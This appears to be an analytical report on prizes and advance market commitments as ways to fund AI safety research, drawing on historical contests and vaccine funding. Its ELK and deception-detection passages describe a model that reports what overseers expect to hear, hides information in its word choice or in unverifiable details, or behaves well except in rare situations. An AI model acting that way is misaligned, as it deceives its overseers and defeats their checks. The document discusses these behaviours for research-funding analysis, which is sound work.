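Brunt and colleagues sorted the prizes, the entries and the relevant British patents into 12 types of farm technology, then checked whether a type attracted more entries and patents when the society offered more prizes for it. If the society favoured technologies that were already improving quickly, its prizes would look more effective than they were. From 1856 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year rotation, so the timing of its prizes didn't depend on which technology was doing well. Brunt and colleagues also separately counted the patents whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force beyond the third year, since few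 people would pay that for a worthless patent.

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 | Renewed patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | Less than +1% | Weaker than for medals |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12% to +16% | +23% |

Medals seem to have done more than money, but the evidence for gold medals is shaky. The society often offered cash and a gold medal for the same technology. Once Brunt and colleagues account for the cash, the effect of a gold medal on entries shrinks and could be due to chance, though it returns in some versions of the analysis. The society announced only 16 gold medals in the years they studied, so a few popular contests could explain the result. They also found no clear effect on patents over the whole century. The case that these prizes led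 to more invention therefore depends on the 17 years of the rotation.

Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same brought 23% more entries, while raising the value without adding prizes brought slightly fewer. In an experiment by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons, a single winner-takes-all prize drew more novel projects, especially from teams, than the same sum split among several winners, according to NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition*. A funder might therefore offer many modest prizes to attract more entrants, or a single large one to attract bolder ideas.

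Some of the extra farm inventions may have displaced other inventions. The 2011 paper found that inventors were not significantly more likely to switch to a technology when it had a prize, and concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the contests, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers wanted. However, the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), says that redirected effort explains part of the increase. Inventors might also have delayed their work until a prize year, or patented more because they were about to show their machines to competitors. The prizes probably produced some new invention, but it is hard to say how much.

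### Inventors who stayed away

The Society of Arts in London, now the Royal Society of Arts, had much less success with its prizes. It began offering them in 1754 but excluded patented inventions. Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, matched about 2,500 of the society's awards with patent records. Inventors with commercially valuable work usually patented it and ignored the prizes, so the society tended to attract less valuable inventions, a problem economists call adverse selection.

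The society also chose its targets badly. It proposed nearly 6,000 prizes between 1754 and 1782 but paid only about a third of them, partly because many attracted no claims. Manufacturing and mechanics, the areas closest to the industrial revolution, received about 16% of the money. In 1795 the society was still offering prizes for spinning wheels, decades after manufacturers had mechanised spinning. A later secretary of the society called its efforts in one field "quite futile". The society eventually gave up most of its prizes and campaigned for better patent laws.

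Judges can also favour the wrong people. Khan (2015) found in *Inventing Prizes* that fewer than 40% of Britain's most important inventors before the Second World War had received any prize or similar honour. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of an award, while scientific or technical training made no significant difference.

Khan's findings and those of Brunt and colleagues conflict less than they appear to. The agricultural society let inventors keep their patents, so an inventor with an excellent plough had no reason not to enter. About two-thirds of the inventions on a standard list of important advances in farm machinery appear among its entries. Its engineers also measured performance, for instance with an instrument that recorded how hard a horse had to pull, which left less room for favouritism than when a committee judges a painting.

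For AI safety, adverse selection would matter most with techniques that also make models more capable. A prize that required full publication might attract few companies with such a technique, because they could earn more by keeping it secret. Adverse selection would be less of a problem for research on rare disasters, which has little commercial value. Favouritism could be a problem in either case. In a small field where the judges know most of the entrants, a funder would have good reason to hide the entrants' names or use a measured test.

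### A hundred miles to the gallon

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) studied a large modern prize, the Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize, while it was running. The prize offered $10 million for clean cars that a company could manufacture commercially and that could travel more than 100 miles on a gallon of petrol, or the equivalent in another fuel. The researchers interviewed and surveyed the teams, spoke to the organisers and watched the main events.

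*Using prizes to spur innovation* (MIT News, 2012) reports that the contest drew 111 teams with 136 vehicles. They included start-ups, racing enthusiasts, families and high school students, and most funded themselves with help from friends and relatives. The teams together spent far more than $10 million, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. Many said winning wasn't a major reason for taking part. They wanted publicity or new markets, or thought it would be fun.

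The organisers had planned one class of vehicle and one race but ended up with two divisions and two additional races. They had to change the rules without being unfair to teams that had already built cars. Murray told MIT News that governments recognise the cost of running a grant programme but "think that prizes come for free".

Three teams met the Automotive X Prize's challenge to build efficient cars, according to Scientific American's *Automotive X Prize winners take a victory lap through New York City*. Their success shows that the target was achievable, but there was no comparison group. We can't tell from this result whether the same people would have built efficient cars without the prize, or whether established carmakers learned anything from them. The competition is better evidence about who enters a large prize and how much work it takes to run one.

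### Four famous contests

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. John Harrison, a clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock that kept accurate time on a moving ship, but he spent years arguing with the board in charge of the reward. Some of the people involved in judging his work were trying to win the money themselves. Parliament paid him a further sum in 1773, but Khan points out that nobody ever officially won the prize. In total, the board spent about £53,000 on awards and almost exactly as much on salaries and other expenses. It also gave Harrison several advances while he worked, so the prize was partly a grant.

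The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to send a reusable crewed spacecraft into space twice within two weeks. It drew 26 teams from seven countries, and Scaled Composites, a Californian aircraft company, won in 2004. Kay's *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* reports that the company had spent about $30 million, and Brunt and colleagues put the total for all teams at more than $100 million. Virgin Galactic licensed the winning technology for space tourism but didn't begin regular commercial flights until 2023.

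The Google Lunar X Prize was harder, and nobody won it. A team had to land a craft on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back images and data (Associated Press, *Google Lunar XPRIZE Competition Ends After 10 Years, With No Winner*). The grand prize was $20 million out of a total of $30 million. Of the 29 teams that registered, five were left at the end (Spaceflight Now, *Organizers confirm no teams will win Google Lunar X Prize*). The organisers extended the deadline several times (Foust, *Eyes no longer on the prize*), but in January 2018 they accepted that nobody would launch by the end of March. XPRIZE, the foundation that ran the contest, blamed fundraising as well as technical and regulatory problems. Teams had already received more than $5 million for reaching milestones, and a lander from one finalist, the Israeli group SpaceIL, reached the Moon in 2019 but crashed.

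DARPA, the US military's research agency, had more success by repeating its contest. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. None of the 15 finalists, chosen from 104 applicants, came close. DARPA doubled the prize for 2005, and a team from Stanford University won. In 2007 it moved the contest to a mock city with other traffic and gave $3.5 million to the top three teams, which brought the total paid in prizes to $5.5 million. Google later hired several of the leading engineers for the project that became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis.

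The driverless-car contests are probably the best case for prizes among these four. DARPA could see at once whether a vehicle had finished, and when every vehicle failed, it held the contest again a year later. Even here, the prize money was only part of the support. DARPA gave some of the 2007 teams development money in advance, and many entrants came from universities whose laboratories already had funding.

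### What the teams' spending shows

Supporters of prizes often point to leverage, meaning the private money that a prize attracts. The $10 million Ansari X Prize did very well on this measure, drawing at least $10 of spending by competing teams for every dollar of prize money.

For society, however, the $100 million is a cost, because the engineers, materials and workshops it paid for could have produced something else. Scaled Composites spent $30 million, so the losing teams spent at least $70 million between them. A leverage ratio doesn't show whether that $70 million was useful. Some of it was well spent if the losing teams tried very different designs, trained engineers or started companies, but if they learned nothing useful, the world paid $100 million for a spacecraft that one company had built for $30 million.

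Duplication is easier to justify when nobody knows which approach will work, because several attempts are more likely to succeed than one. But this holds only if the attempts use different approaches, since teams that try the same idea tend to fail together.

An unclaimed prize can also look cheaper than it was. When the lunar contest ended, Google kept the $20 million grand prize, and the teams and their backers bore the cost of the attempts. This is attractive to a funder who runs only one contest, but if the funder plans several, teams may be less willing to enter the next one. Khan similarly argues that each time organisers refuse to pay somebody who has met a prize's conditions, later promises become less believable.

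Prizes in AI safety would often take up researchers' time. If each of 200 entrants spent a week on a proposal, together they would spend about four years of work, worth around $600,000 at $150,000 a year, in a field that is already short of people. The field would lose less if most of the entrants were students or newcomers who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

Famous winners also give a misleading picture of how often prizes succeed. People remember the longitude reward because of Harrison, but Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums for the same discovery and eventually gave up. The Royal Agricultural Society had failures too. Nesta, a British innovation charity, lists no winner for the £1,000 the society offered in 1852 for a cheap fertiliser as good as guano. Researchers can add to the problem, as Kay did by choosing three sets of contests that were already "widely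 regarded as successful". A proper estimate of the success rate would require a list of prizes made when funders announced them, before anyone knew the results.

### AI safety's own prizes

AI safety prizes have mostly been small, and they have varied widely in how precisely they defined success. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran in 2017 and 2018, hardly defined it at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano invited new published work on alignment and chose what they thought was best. In the first round they gave $15,000 to six entrants. The top award went to Scott Garrabrant for an essay on four forms of Goodhart's law, which he and David Manheim later developed into a paper that other safety researchers have used. But Garrabrant already worked full time on AI safety, so he might well have written the essay without the prize.

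The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, tried a more demanding form of judging in early 2022. Its contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report honestly on things it represents internally but people can't see.

ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and hack the camera so that the picture stays the same. The system's internal calculations may still reflect the theft. Researchers could train a "reporter" to answer questions using those calculations, but it might learn to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. This reporter would look as good as an honest one in every case that people can check.

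Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter. The rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the situations in which earlier ideas failed. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it handled all of them, forcing ARC to think of a new situation to defeat it. An idea that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it was promising enough or if defeating it required a new insight.

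The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. No proposal won the top prize of $50,000, but ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

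One popular idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI system found its answers useful, since true answers should be more useful than plausible ones. ARC replied that the reporter could pass hidden information to the second system through its choice of words, while still telling people what they expected to hear. Some entrants restricted the possible answers to prevent this. ARC then described a harder case, in which the reporter hides its message in details that people cannot check, such as events on the far side of the Moon.

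ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and they were more similar to each other than it had expected. Readers can't see this weakness of open contests in a list of entrants, because 197 proposals may contain only a handful of different ideas. ARC also admitted that it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

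The contest did little to solve the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later published a paper on a mathematical question central to its work on ELK, but it isn't clear that any entry contributed to it. The contest may have been a cheap way to find and train people, however. One of its main purposes was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, went on to do safety research at Anthropic, and Jacob Hilton, another winner, later joined ARC. But Hilton was already a researcher at OpenAI, and talented people who enter such contests may be heading for the field anyway.

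### Prizes for tests and tools

In other contests, entrants submitted something the judges could run. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers tested each submission on models of several sizes, and reviewers judged how important and surprising the result was. Eleven tasks won awards. In one, the model had to redefine a familiar symbol, for instance by treating π as 462, and then give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the new definition and answer 3.

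Researchers at Google soon tested the winning tasks on much larger models. On six of the eleven, performance fell as models grew and then began to rise again, and only four still showed a steady decline. The follow-up made the contest more useful to science because it gave researchers a reason not to assume that a trend would continue, and it showed that a prize-winning result about AI can quickly go out of date.

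SafeBench, a $250,000 competition run by the Center for AI Safety, awarded prizes for new safety benchmarks. Eight won in 2025, including AgentDojo, which tests how well AI agents resist prompt injection, and Cybench, which tests how well agents solve hacking problems. AI developers and government testers have used both, so they are among the most useful work any safety prize has rewarded. But both were public and in use before the judges announced the winners. SafeBench may have encouraged some teams to build or improve a benchmark, but for others it was closer to a reward for work they were already doing.

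DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, was far larger. Teams built systems that used AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. This work uses AI to defend society more than it makes AI models themselves safe, though Bengio and colleagues included such defences in the work their reserved third could fund.

For the final, the organisers planted 70 flaws in widely used programs. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, won $4 million. DARPA had the finalists release their systems publicly, and offered more money to teams that helped the maintainers of important software use these systems.

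The challenge cost about $29.5 million in prizes, but only $8.5 million went to the winners of the final. DARPA gave $7 million to small companies at the start so that they could afford to compete, and $14 million to the seven teams that got through the semifinal. DARPA therefore paid most of the money before the final, in stages that depended on progress.

In 2025, the AI company Martian announced a $1 million prize for interpretability, with an emphasis on models that write code. It is unclear what the prize has produced so far. Prizes will be harder to use for interpretability than for software security, because people still disagree about what counts as explaining a model.

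### When prizes worked

The most successful contests had testable goals, such as getting a vehicle to the end of a desert course or removing a software flaw. Judges can be fairly rigorous without a physical test by trying to break each proposal, as they did in the ELK contest. But this takes expert time, and a proposal that survives may still have flaws the judges didn't think of. A clear test also doesn't make a goal achievable. Nobody won the lunar prize, though its rules were as clear as those of the driverless-car contests. DARPA's habit of running a contest again with a new prize is sensible because a funder rarely knows in advance how hard the problem is.

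Entrants also needed money. Scaled Composites had a billionaire backer, Paul Allen, and the makers of farm machines had businesses to support them. The lunar teams had to raise their own funds, and most couldn't raise enough. This is less of a problem for a contest like ELK, which a student can enter with a laptop and a free week. But few small teams could afford the compute to build a tool that finds hidden goals in large models, unless the funder paid them in stages, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

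Small prizes drew in so much private spending because, in most of the successful cases, the winning work was also valuable outside the contest. An award from the Royal Agricultural Society helped to sell ploughs. The winning spacecraft attracted a tourism company, and engineers from the driverless-car contests found employers with far more money than DARPA had offered.

Safety research on rare disasters is the least likely to meet this condition, and a medal would do little to change that. Reputation can partly make up for the missing market, since a good entry may lead to a job in the field. That is probably enough for essays, benchmarks and small experiments. For an expensive tool with few natural buyers, the funder can't count on entrants to spend $10 for every dollar of prize money. The prize would have to cover most of the cost or come with a promise to buy the tool once it exists.

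## How advance market commitments have worked

The first large advance market commitment (AMC) was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, when pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year, Britain, Italy, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. They paid by the dose instead of offering a prize for making a suitable vaccine, because they also wanted companies to produce it in huge quantities and sell it cheaply for ten years.

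### The contract for the pneumococcal vaccine

A vaccine maker has to pay for research and a factory before it can sell anything. Once it has spent that money, governments can press for a price that covers only the cost of making each extra dose, since the company would rather accept that price than leave its factory idle. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the advance market commitment as a solution, because donors commit to a subsidy before the company invests.

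The donors needed a specification, known as a target product profile. It had about a dozen requirements, according to *How to start an advance market commitment* (Works in Progress, 2024), an article by one of the people who launched the carbon-removal buyer Frontier. The vaccine had to be safe and effective in young children and protect against the strains common in poor countries, but it could be of any type. An independent committee decided whether each product qualified. Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, ran the programme, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, signed the contracts.

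Each company promised to supply a fixed number of doses a year for up to ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The expected need was 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to meet some fraction of it earned the same fraction of the $1.5 billion. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* records that the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year in March 2010. Each promise covered 15% of the need, so each company earned $225 million. UNICEF paid this out as an extra $3.50 on each early dose until the money ran out.

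| One company's contract | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| At the capped price | 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

At 30 million doses a year, the top-up would last a little over two years. The company would get its subsidy early, when it had a factory to pay for, and would then have to keep selling at the capped price for almost eight more years.

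Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), three economists who helped to design the programme, explain in *Advance Market Commitments* why the subsidy depended on capacity. If the donors had simply added $3.50 to the price of every dose, the fund would have covered about 429 million doses. A lone supplier with a small factory could have collected the entire $1.5 billion, and a bigger factory would only have brought it the money sooner. Under the formula the donors chose, a company that promised 60 million doses a year earned twice as much as one that promised 30 million.

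The AMC guaranteed a price more firmly than sales. Under the standard contract, the buyers committed to buying only 20%, 15% and 10% of the yearly quantity in the first three years. In 2013 Pfizer cut its price to $3.40, and then to $3.30, in return for a financial guarantee on 80% of the doses due by the end of 2015. A funder may therefore get a lower price by taking on more of the risk that demand falls short.

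The $1.5 billion was only part of the cost. In 2019 Gavi sent UNICEF $448 million for pneumococcal vaccine, of which $74 million came from the AMC fund, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. The rest came from Gavi's general budget and mainly covered the capped price of the doses. The companies could accept a ten-year price cap partly because a large buyer was likely to keep buying throughout.

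### What the programme achieved

Kremer and colleagues report that three vaccines met the specification in the programme's first decade and that countries immunised more than 150 million children. Gavi later put the number at more than 215 million by the end of 2019. By then the vaccine was reaching 49% of children in the countries Gavi supports, just above the worldwide average of 48%.

The usual estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives comes from a forecast of the deaths vaccination would prevent by 2020, rather than a count. Kremer and colleagues also cite an estimate that the vaccine cost only $83 for each year of healthy life it saved. Chen (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, estimated 851 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for local prices. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the vaccine may have been much less cost-effective than the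 lower one implies.

Poor countries might have got the vaccine without the AMC, so even a perfect estimate of the vaccine's effects would not show what the AMC achieved. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual". Their best substitute is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC.

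For each year after a vaccine's launch, researchers divided the share of children who received it in Gavi countries by the share worldwide. By this measure, Gavi countries caught up with the world almost five years sooner with the pneumococcal vaccine than with the rotavirus vaccine. If they had caught up at the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

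A comparison with a single vaccine is weak evidence, because the shorter supply of rotavirus vaccine may have had nothing to do with its lack of an AMC. However, Joel Tan looked at other vaccines and found that they had reached even fewer children, so rotavirus was a cautious choice of comparison. *Unjournal Evals: Advance Market Commitments*, which summarises his review and two others, adds that he thought the gain in healthy life was probably overstated, because pneumococcal disease had been declining in poor countries for two decades before the AMC.

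Other efforts also helped. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* mentions a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization (WHO) before the AMC began and a separate programme to speed up vaccine introduction. Gavi's final evaluation finds it plausible that demand would have been high without an AMC, because the disease was so common. The AMC probably brought the vaccine to poor countries sooner, but it is unlikely to account for the whole five years.

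### Paying for a vaccine that already existed

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors chose the wrong disease. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine covering the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and that versions for poor countries were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge. In MSF's view, no new research was needed, and poor countries lacked the vaccine because it was expensive.

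MSF is largely right about the research. Gavi's final evaluation found no evidence that the AMC had sped up any vaccine already in development, although the AMC did encourage companies to put several doses in each vial, which lowered the cost per dose. The donors had mostly bought factory capacity. Kremer and colleagues do not dispute this. They describe the vaccine as close to completion and say the main challenge was getting companies to make enough of it.

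Even so, shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014 and delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. MSF blames forecasts that were too low, because the companies built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. Gavi's final evaluation says the forecasts were too optimistic, which made manufacturers less confident. Both accounts could be true of different years. An AMC that pays for capacity needs a forecast of demand, and an error in either direction does harm.

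The other complaint is about price. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund, but cut their prices by only about 15% over the decade. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India, a low-cost manufacturer, agreed to supply the vaccine for $2.00 a dose, but it received just 5% of the fund. Pfizer and GSK's contracts were for 1.65 billion doses, so each dollar off the price would have saved $1.65 billion, more than the donors' entire $1.5 billion.

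Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors had to offer a price the companies would accept, which could be well above the cost of manufacture. A company might fear, for instance, that a low price in poor countries would lead richer ones to demand discounts. Nobody outside the companies knew the lowest acceptable price, and a refusal would have done far more harm than paying a little too much. By the economists' calculation, whether $2.00 would have been a better offer than $3.50 depends on how much good the savings could have done elsewhere.

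| Cost of saving a year of healthy life in some other way | Offering $2.00 is better only if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

This defence is good if the donors' next-best project was an ordinary health programme, but much weaker if they could have found something almost as cheap as the vaccine was supposed to be. The calculation also assumes that the vaccine did as much good as the early estimates suggested.

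Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted a lower price at the start, since both stayed in the programme after prices fell. But MSF reports that Pfizer and GSK charged Gavi about $9 to vaccinate a child, compared with as much as $80 in middle-income countries that did not qualify for Gavi's support.

The donors had hoped that a new competitor would lower prices much earlier. UNICEF held back part of the fund at each round of contracts to attract one. This may have helped bring in the Serum Institute, which also received substantial push funding, but the institute didn't qualify until the programme's last year.

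### Close and distant products

Michael Kremer and colleagues distinguish technologically close products, such as a vaccine in late trials, from distant ones that nobody yet knows how to make. When Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004, they had distant products in mind, such as malaria vaccines, a leading example.

| | Close product | Distant product |
|---|---|---|
| What the money mainly has to encourage | Enough factories | Research |
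| What the company knows and the funder doesn't | Its production costs | How likely its approach is to work |
| How to divide the fund | Among several suppliers, according to the capacity they promise | Mostly to the first success |
| What guards against a useless product | A detailed specification | Buyers who must pay part of the price |

When a product is close to being developed, having several suppliers helps because competition holds down prices and reduces the risk of shortages. When a product is further off, setting money aside for later entrants reduces the reward for the first company to succeed. If a company needs a $1 billion reward to justify the research, a $1 billion fund split among three companies may attract none of them. A funder who concentrates the reward on one company has to rely on a long-term price cap, with penalties if supply fails, and such contracts can be hard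 to enforce.

The buyers' own payments matter more for a product that is years away, because the funder has to write the specification so far in advance. A malaria vaccine might meet every requirement and still be useless by the time it arrives, for instance if scientists had already wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. If countries must pay a small part of the price, they will decline a vaccine they don't want, and the donors will keep their money.

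When a product is already close to being developed, the safeguard of making countries pay part of the price can do more harm than good. Poor countries paid at least 20 cents a dose for the pneumococcal vaccine. On the economists' least favourable assumptions, making it free would have been worthwhile if this had led to about 5% more vaccinations. India didn't start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. Adopting it as widely as another recent vaccine could have added 53% more vaccinations, but nobody knows whether the charge was what held India back.

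Kremer and colleagues suspect that distant products would bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer nearly finished ones. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC, and for a specification that suits its product and excludes its rivals'. A distant product has fewer lobbyists, and the politician who backs it may have left office by the time it succeeds.

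The pneumococcal programme can't show whether an advance market commitment (AMC) would work for a product that is still far from being developed. David Manheim, who reviewed the economists' paper, strongly supports AMCs for global health but thinks they are less useful for such distant technologies.

### Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 the US government promised to buy 900 million doses of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which ones would work. Drug companies worried that a rival might finish first and take the whole market. With a guaranteed order, a company could invest in a vaccine even if it expected to come third.

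The government also used a lot of push funding. It offered Moderna up to $955 million for development and trials, and separately ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion. Pfizer took no American money for research. It accepted a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, which the government would pay for only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer's partner BioNTech received development money from the German government. Americans were getting both vaccines by the end of 2020, so these two cases don't show which type of funding worked better.

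The combination made sense because the government wanted companies to build factories while trials were still running, and a company normally waits for good results first. Push funding let some companies build early, with the government bearing much of the loss if the trial failed, and the orders gave them a reason to finish. Manheim argues that the main obstacles were testing, approval and manufacturing. If so, a promise to buy would not have been enough for companies that couldn't pay for those steps themselves.

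Poorer countries relied on the COVAX AMC, which Gavi modelled partly on the pneumococcal programme. AstraZeneca promised it at least 300 million doses once regulators approved the company's vaccine, according to Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*. In June 2021, despite severe delays, COVAX still expected to deliver its target of 1.8 billion doses to these countries by early 2022, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Gavi Board strengthens commitment to reaching the most vulnerable through routine immunisation* (2021). By mid-January 2022, COVAX had delivered only about a billion doses to all countries, rich and poor.

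Rich countries had ordered vaccines before COVAX did, and India had restricted exports from the Serum Institute, one of COVAX's main suppliers. When a product is scarce, donors who have promised to pay for it may still be supplied after other buyers.

### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier buys the permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air on behalf of companies such as Stripe, Alphabet and Shopify. It started in 2022 with $925 million, when all buyers had spent only about $30 million on permanent removal. Inventors had little reason to expect customers, because almost any company with a climate target can meet it more cheaply in other ways.

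In its specification, Frontier asks for methods that keep carbon out of the air for more than 1,000 years and could eventually remove over half a billion tons a year for less than $100 a ton. No supplier can do that yet, so Frontier buys expensive early tons from companies that its staff judge might eventually meet the specification. Frontier consulted some of the economists behind AMCs, and one asked whether this arrangement was an AMC.

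Frontier pays in two ways. A young company can get a "prepurchase", typically $500,000 in advance, which is close to a grant. Most of the money goes to "offtakes", contracts that pay only for tons the company delivers. Under one offtake, the Canadian company NULIFE will receive $44.2 million if it removes 122,000 tons by 2030, or about $362 a ton (Frontier, 2025). A company can show such a contract to a bank when it wants a loan to build a plant.

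By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had contracted $679 million for about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal, and suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%, according to Frontier's *Progress*. The average price was about $370 a ton, nearly four times the long-term target. Most of the contracts still have years to run, so not all of the other 95% is late. More than two-thirds of the deliveries came after November 2025, which suggests that deliveries are speeding up. But Frontier (2026) told its buyers that many suppliers had been late or had fallen short in 2025 because of faulty hardware, slow verification and waits for underground storage.

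The evidence that Frontier created an industry is stronger than the evidence that the industry will succeed. In Frontier's anonymous survey of companies with prepurchases, 71% of founders said its launch had played a role in their decision to start their company. These founders had a reason to please Frontier, their customer, and the survey left out anyone it had turned down. Still, the number of companies in the field has grown from about a dozen in 2022 to hundreds.

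Frontier raised another $915 million in June 2026, and Anthropic is one of the buyers. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says the main question is now whether there will be enough demand. Removing billions of tons a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and only governments could require or pay for removal on that scale. Carbon removal does not yet have a buyer like Gavi, which paid for the pneumococcal vaccine once the subsidy ran out.

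Frontier also needs a lot of skilled labour. It had about 16 staff in 2024 and contracted $264 million in 2025, or roughly $16 million per employee if the team was still that size. That is about half the amount Muehlhauser expects a new AI safety grantmaker to handle, though Frontier's staff also work on contracts and policy. This suggests that a funder who has to judge unfinished technologies can't avoid the shortage of grantmakers by structuring its funding as purchases instead of grants.

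### An audit tool for AI

In a comment on *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a forum summary of the Works in Progress article, a reader mentions a group that is considering an AMC for "AI safety credits", but doesn't explain what a credit would measure. A funder can pay per dose of vaccine or per ton of carbon dioxide, but safety research has no natural unit, so the funder would have to start with a particular product.

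Works in Progress suggests three conditions for a good advance market commitment. Developers must be holding back because they doubt that anyone will pay enough. The funder must be able to describe the product without knowing who could best make it. The product must still need support after someone has invented it, until ordinary buyers can take over. If the funder needs only the invention, a prize is simpler.

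One candidate for an advance market commitment is a tool that outside auditors could use to search AI models for hidden goals. The buyers could be AI companies, evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, government institutes, insurers, or large businesses that rely on a model. There would be few buyers, since only a handful of companies train the most advanced models.

The vaccine contract would need changes, because software costs almost nothing to copy. The funder could pay for each audit rather than each copy, since audits need skilled staff and compute. Suppose donors put up $30 million and expect demand for 50 audits a year for four years. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A supplier that promises 10 audits a year, at no more than $200,000 each, earns 20% of the fund, or $6 million. The donors pay this as an extra $300,000 on each of its first 20 audits. If $200,000 roughly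 covers the cost of an audit, the supplier has $6 million towards the cost of inventing the tool.

The donors could use the earlier test with planted goals and add a limit on compute. They would need to revise the specification often, because a tool that works on this year's models may fail on next year's. The Serum Institute's vaccine, by contrast, could qualify in 2020 under requirements from the previous decade. The donors might therefore offer a two-year contract and make suppliers pass a new test whenever models changed substantially. They would also have to move faster than the vaccine donors, who took just over three years from their pledge to the first contract. Frontier took about seven months from idea to launch.

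A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could run the test if it kept its models secret and had no stake in any supplier. Neither the supplier nor the AI company should run it, since both might gain from an easy test.

The usual market test, in which buyers pay part of the price, could backfire for AI auditing tools. Governments that bought the vaccine wanted it to work, but an AI company that pays for an audit of its own model may prefer a tool that finds nothing. The most popular tool could therefore be the worst one. Donors could avoid this by letting the company's insurer, regulator or business customers choose the tool, even if the company paid part of the price.

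Lack of demand seems to be part of the problem. A start-up that spent $6 million on such a tool would have very few possible customers, and each could bargain the price down once the tool existed, as governments can with a vaccine maker. A guaranteed top-up would help, but the start-up would also need access to advanced models while it developed the tool, and a promise of future sales doesn't provide that. The donors could ask AI companies to grant access as a condition of receiving subsidised audits. If only Anthropic or OpenAI could build the tool, an ordinary contract would be simpler.

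The weakest point is the lack of a guaranteed long-term buyer. Some AI companies already invite outside evaluators in, but they can stop. If a law or an insurance policy required regular audits, suppliers could expect sales after the fund ran out. Without such a requirement, the donors could spend $30 million on four years of audits and the suppliers could still close afterward.

### A method for detecting deception

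A method for showing that a model isn't deceiving its testers would be worth far more than an audit tool, but it is a long way off. It would also be more knowledge than product. Any company could use it once it was published, so the funder would have no natural number of units to buy. Companies might still pay for help in applying the method, but a prize would suit the invention itself better than an AMC.

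The funder would also struggle to write a specification, because planted deceptions are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Medical researchers can test a vaccine without fully understanding how it works, by giving it to one group and not another and counting how many people in each fall ill. Researchers can't count deceptions by ordinary models in the same way, because the successful ones go undetected.

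The same problem removes the safeguard that Kremer and colleagues recommend for distant products. Health ministries can see whether children still get pneumonia, and can stop buying a vaccine that doesn't work. An AI company could use a faulty deception test for years without noticing a problem, particularly if its models behaved well except in rare, important situations. Its willingness to keep paying would therefore be weak evidence that the test worked.

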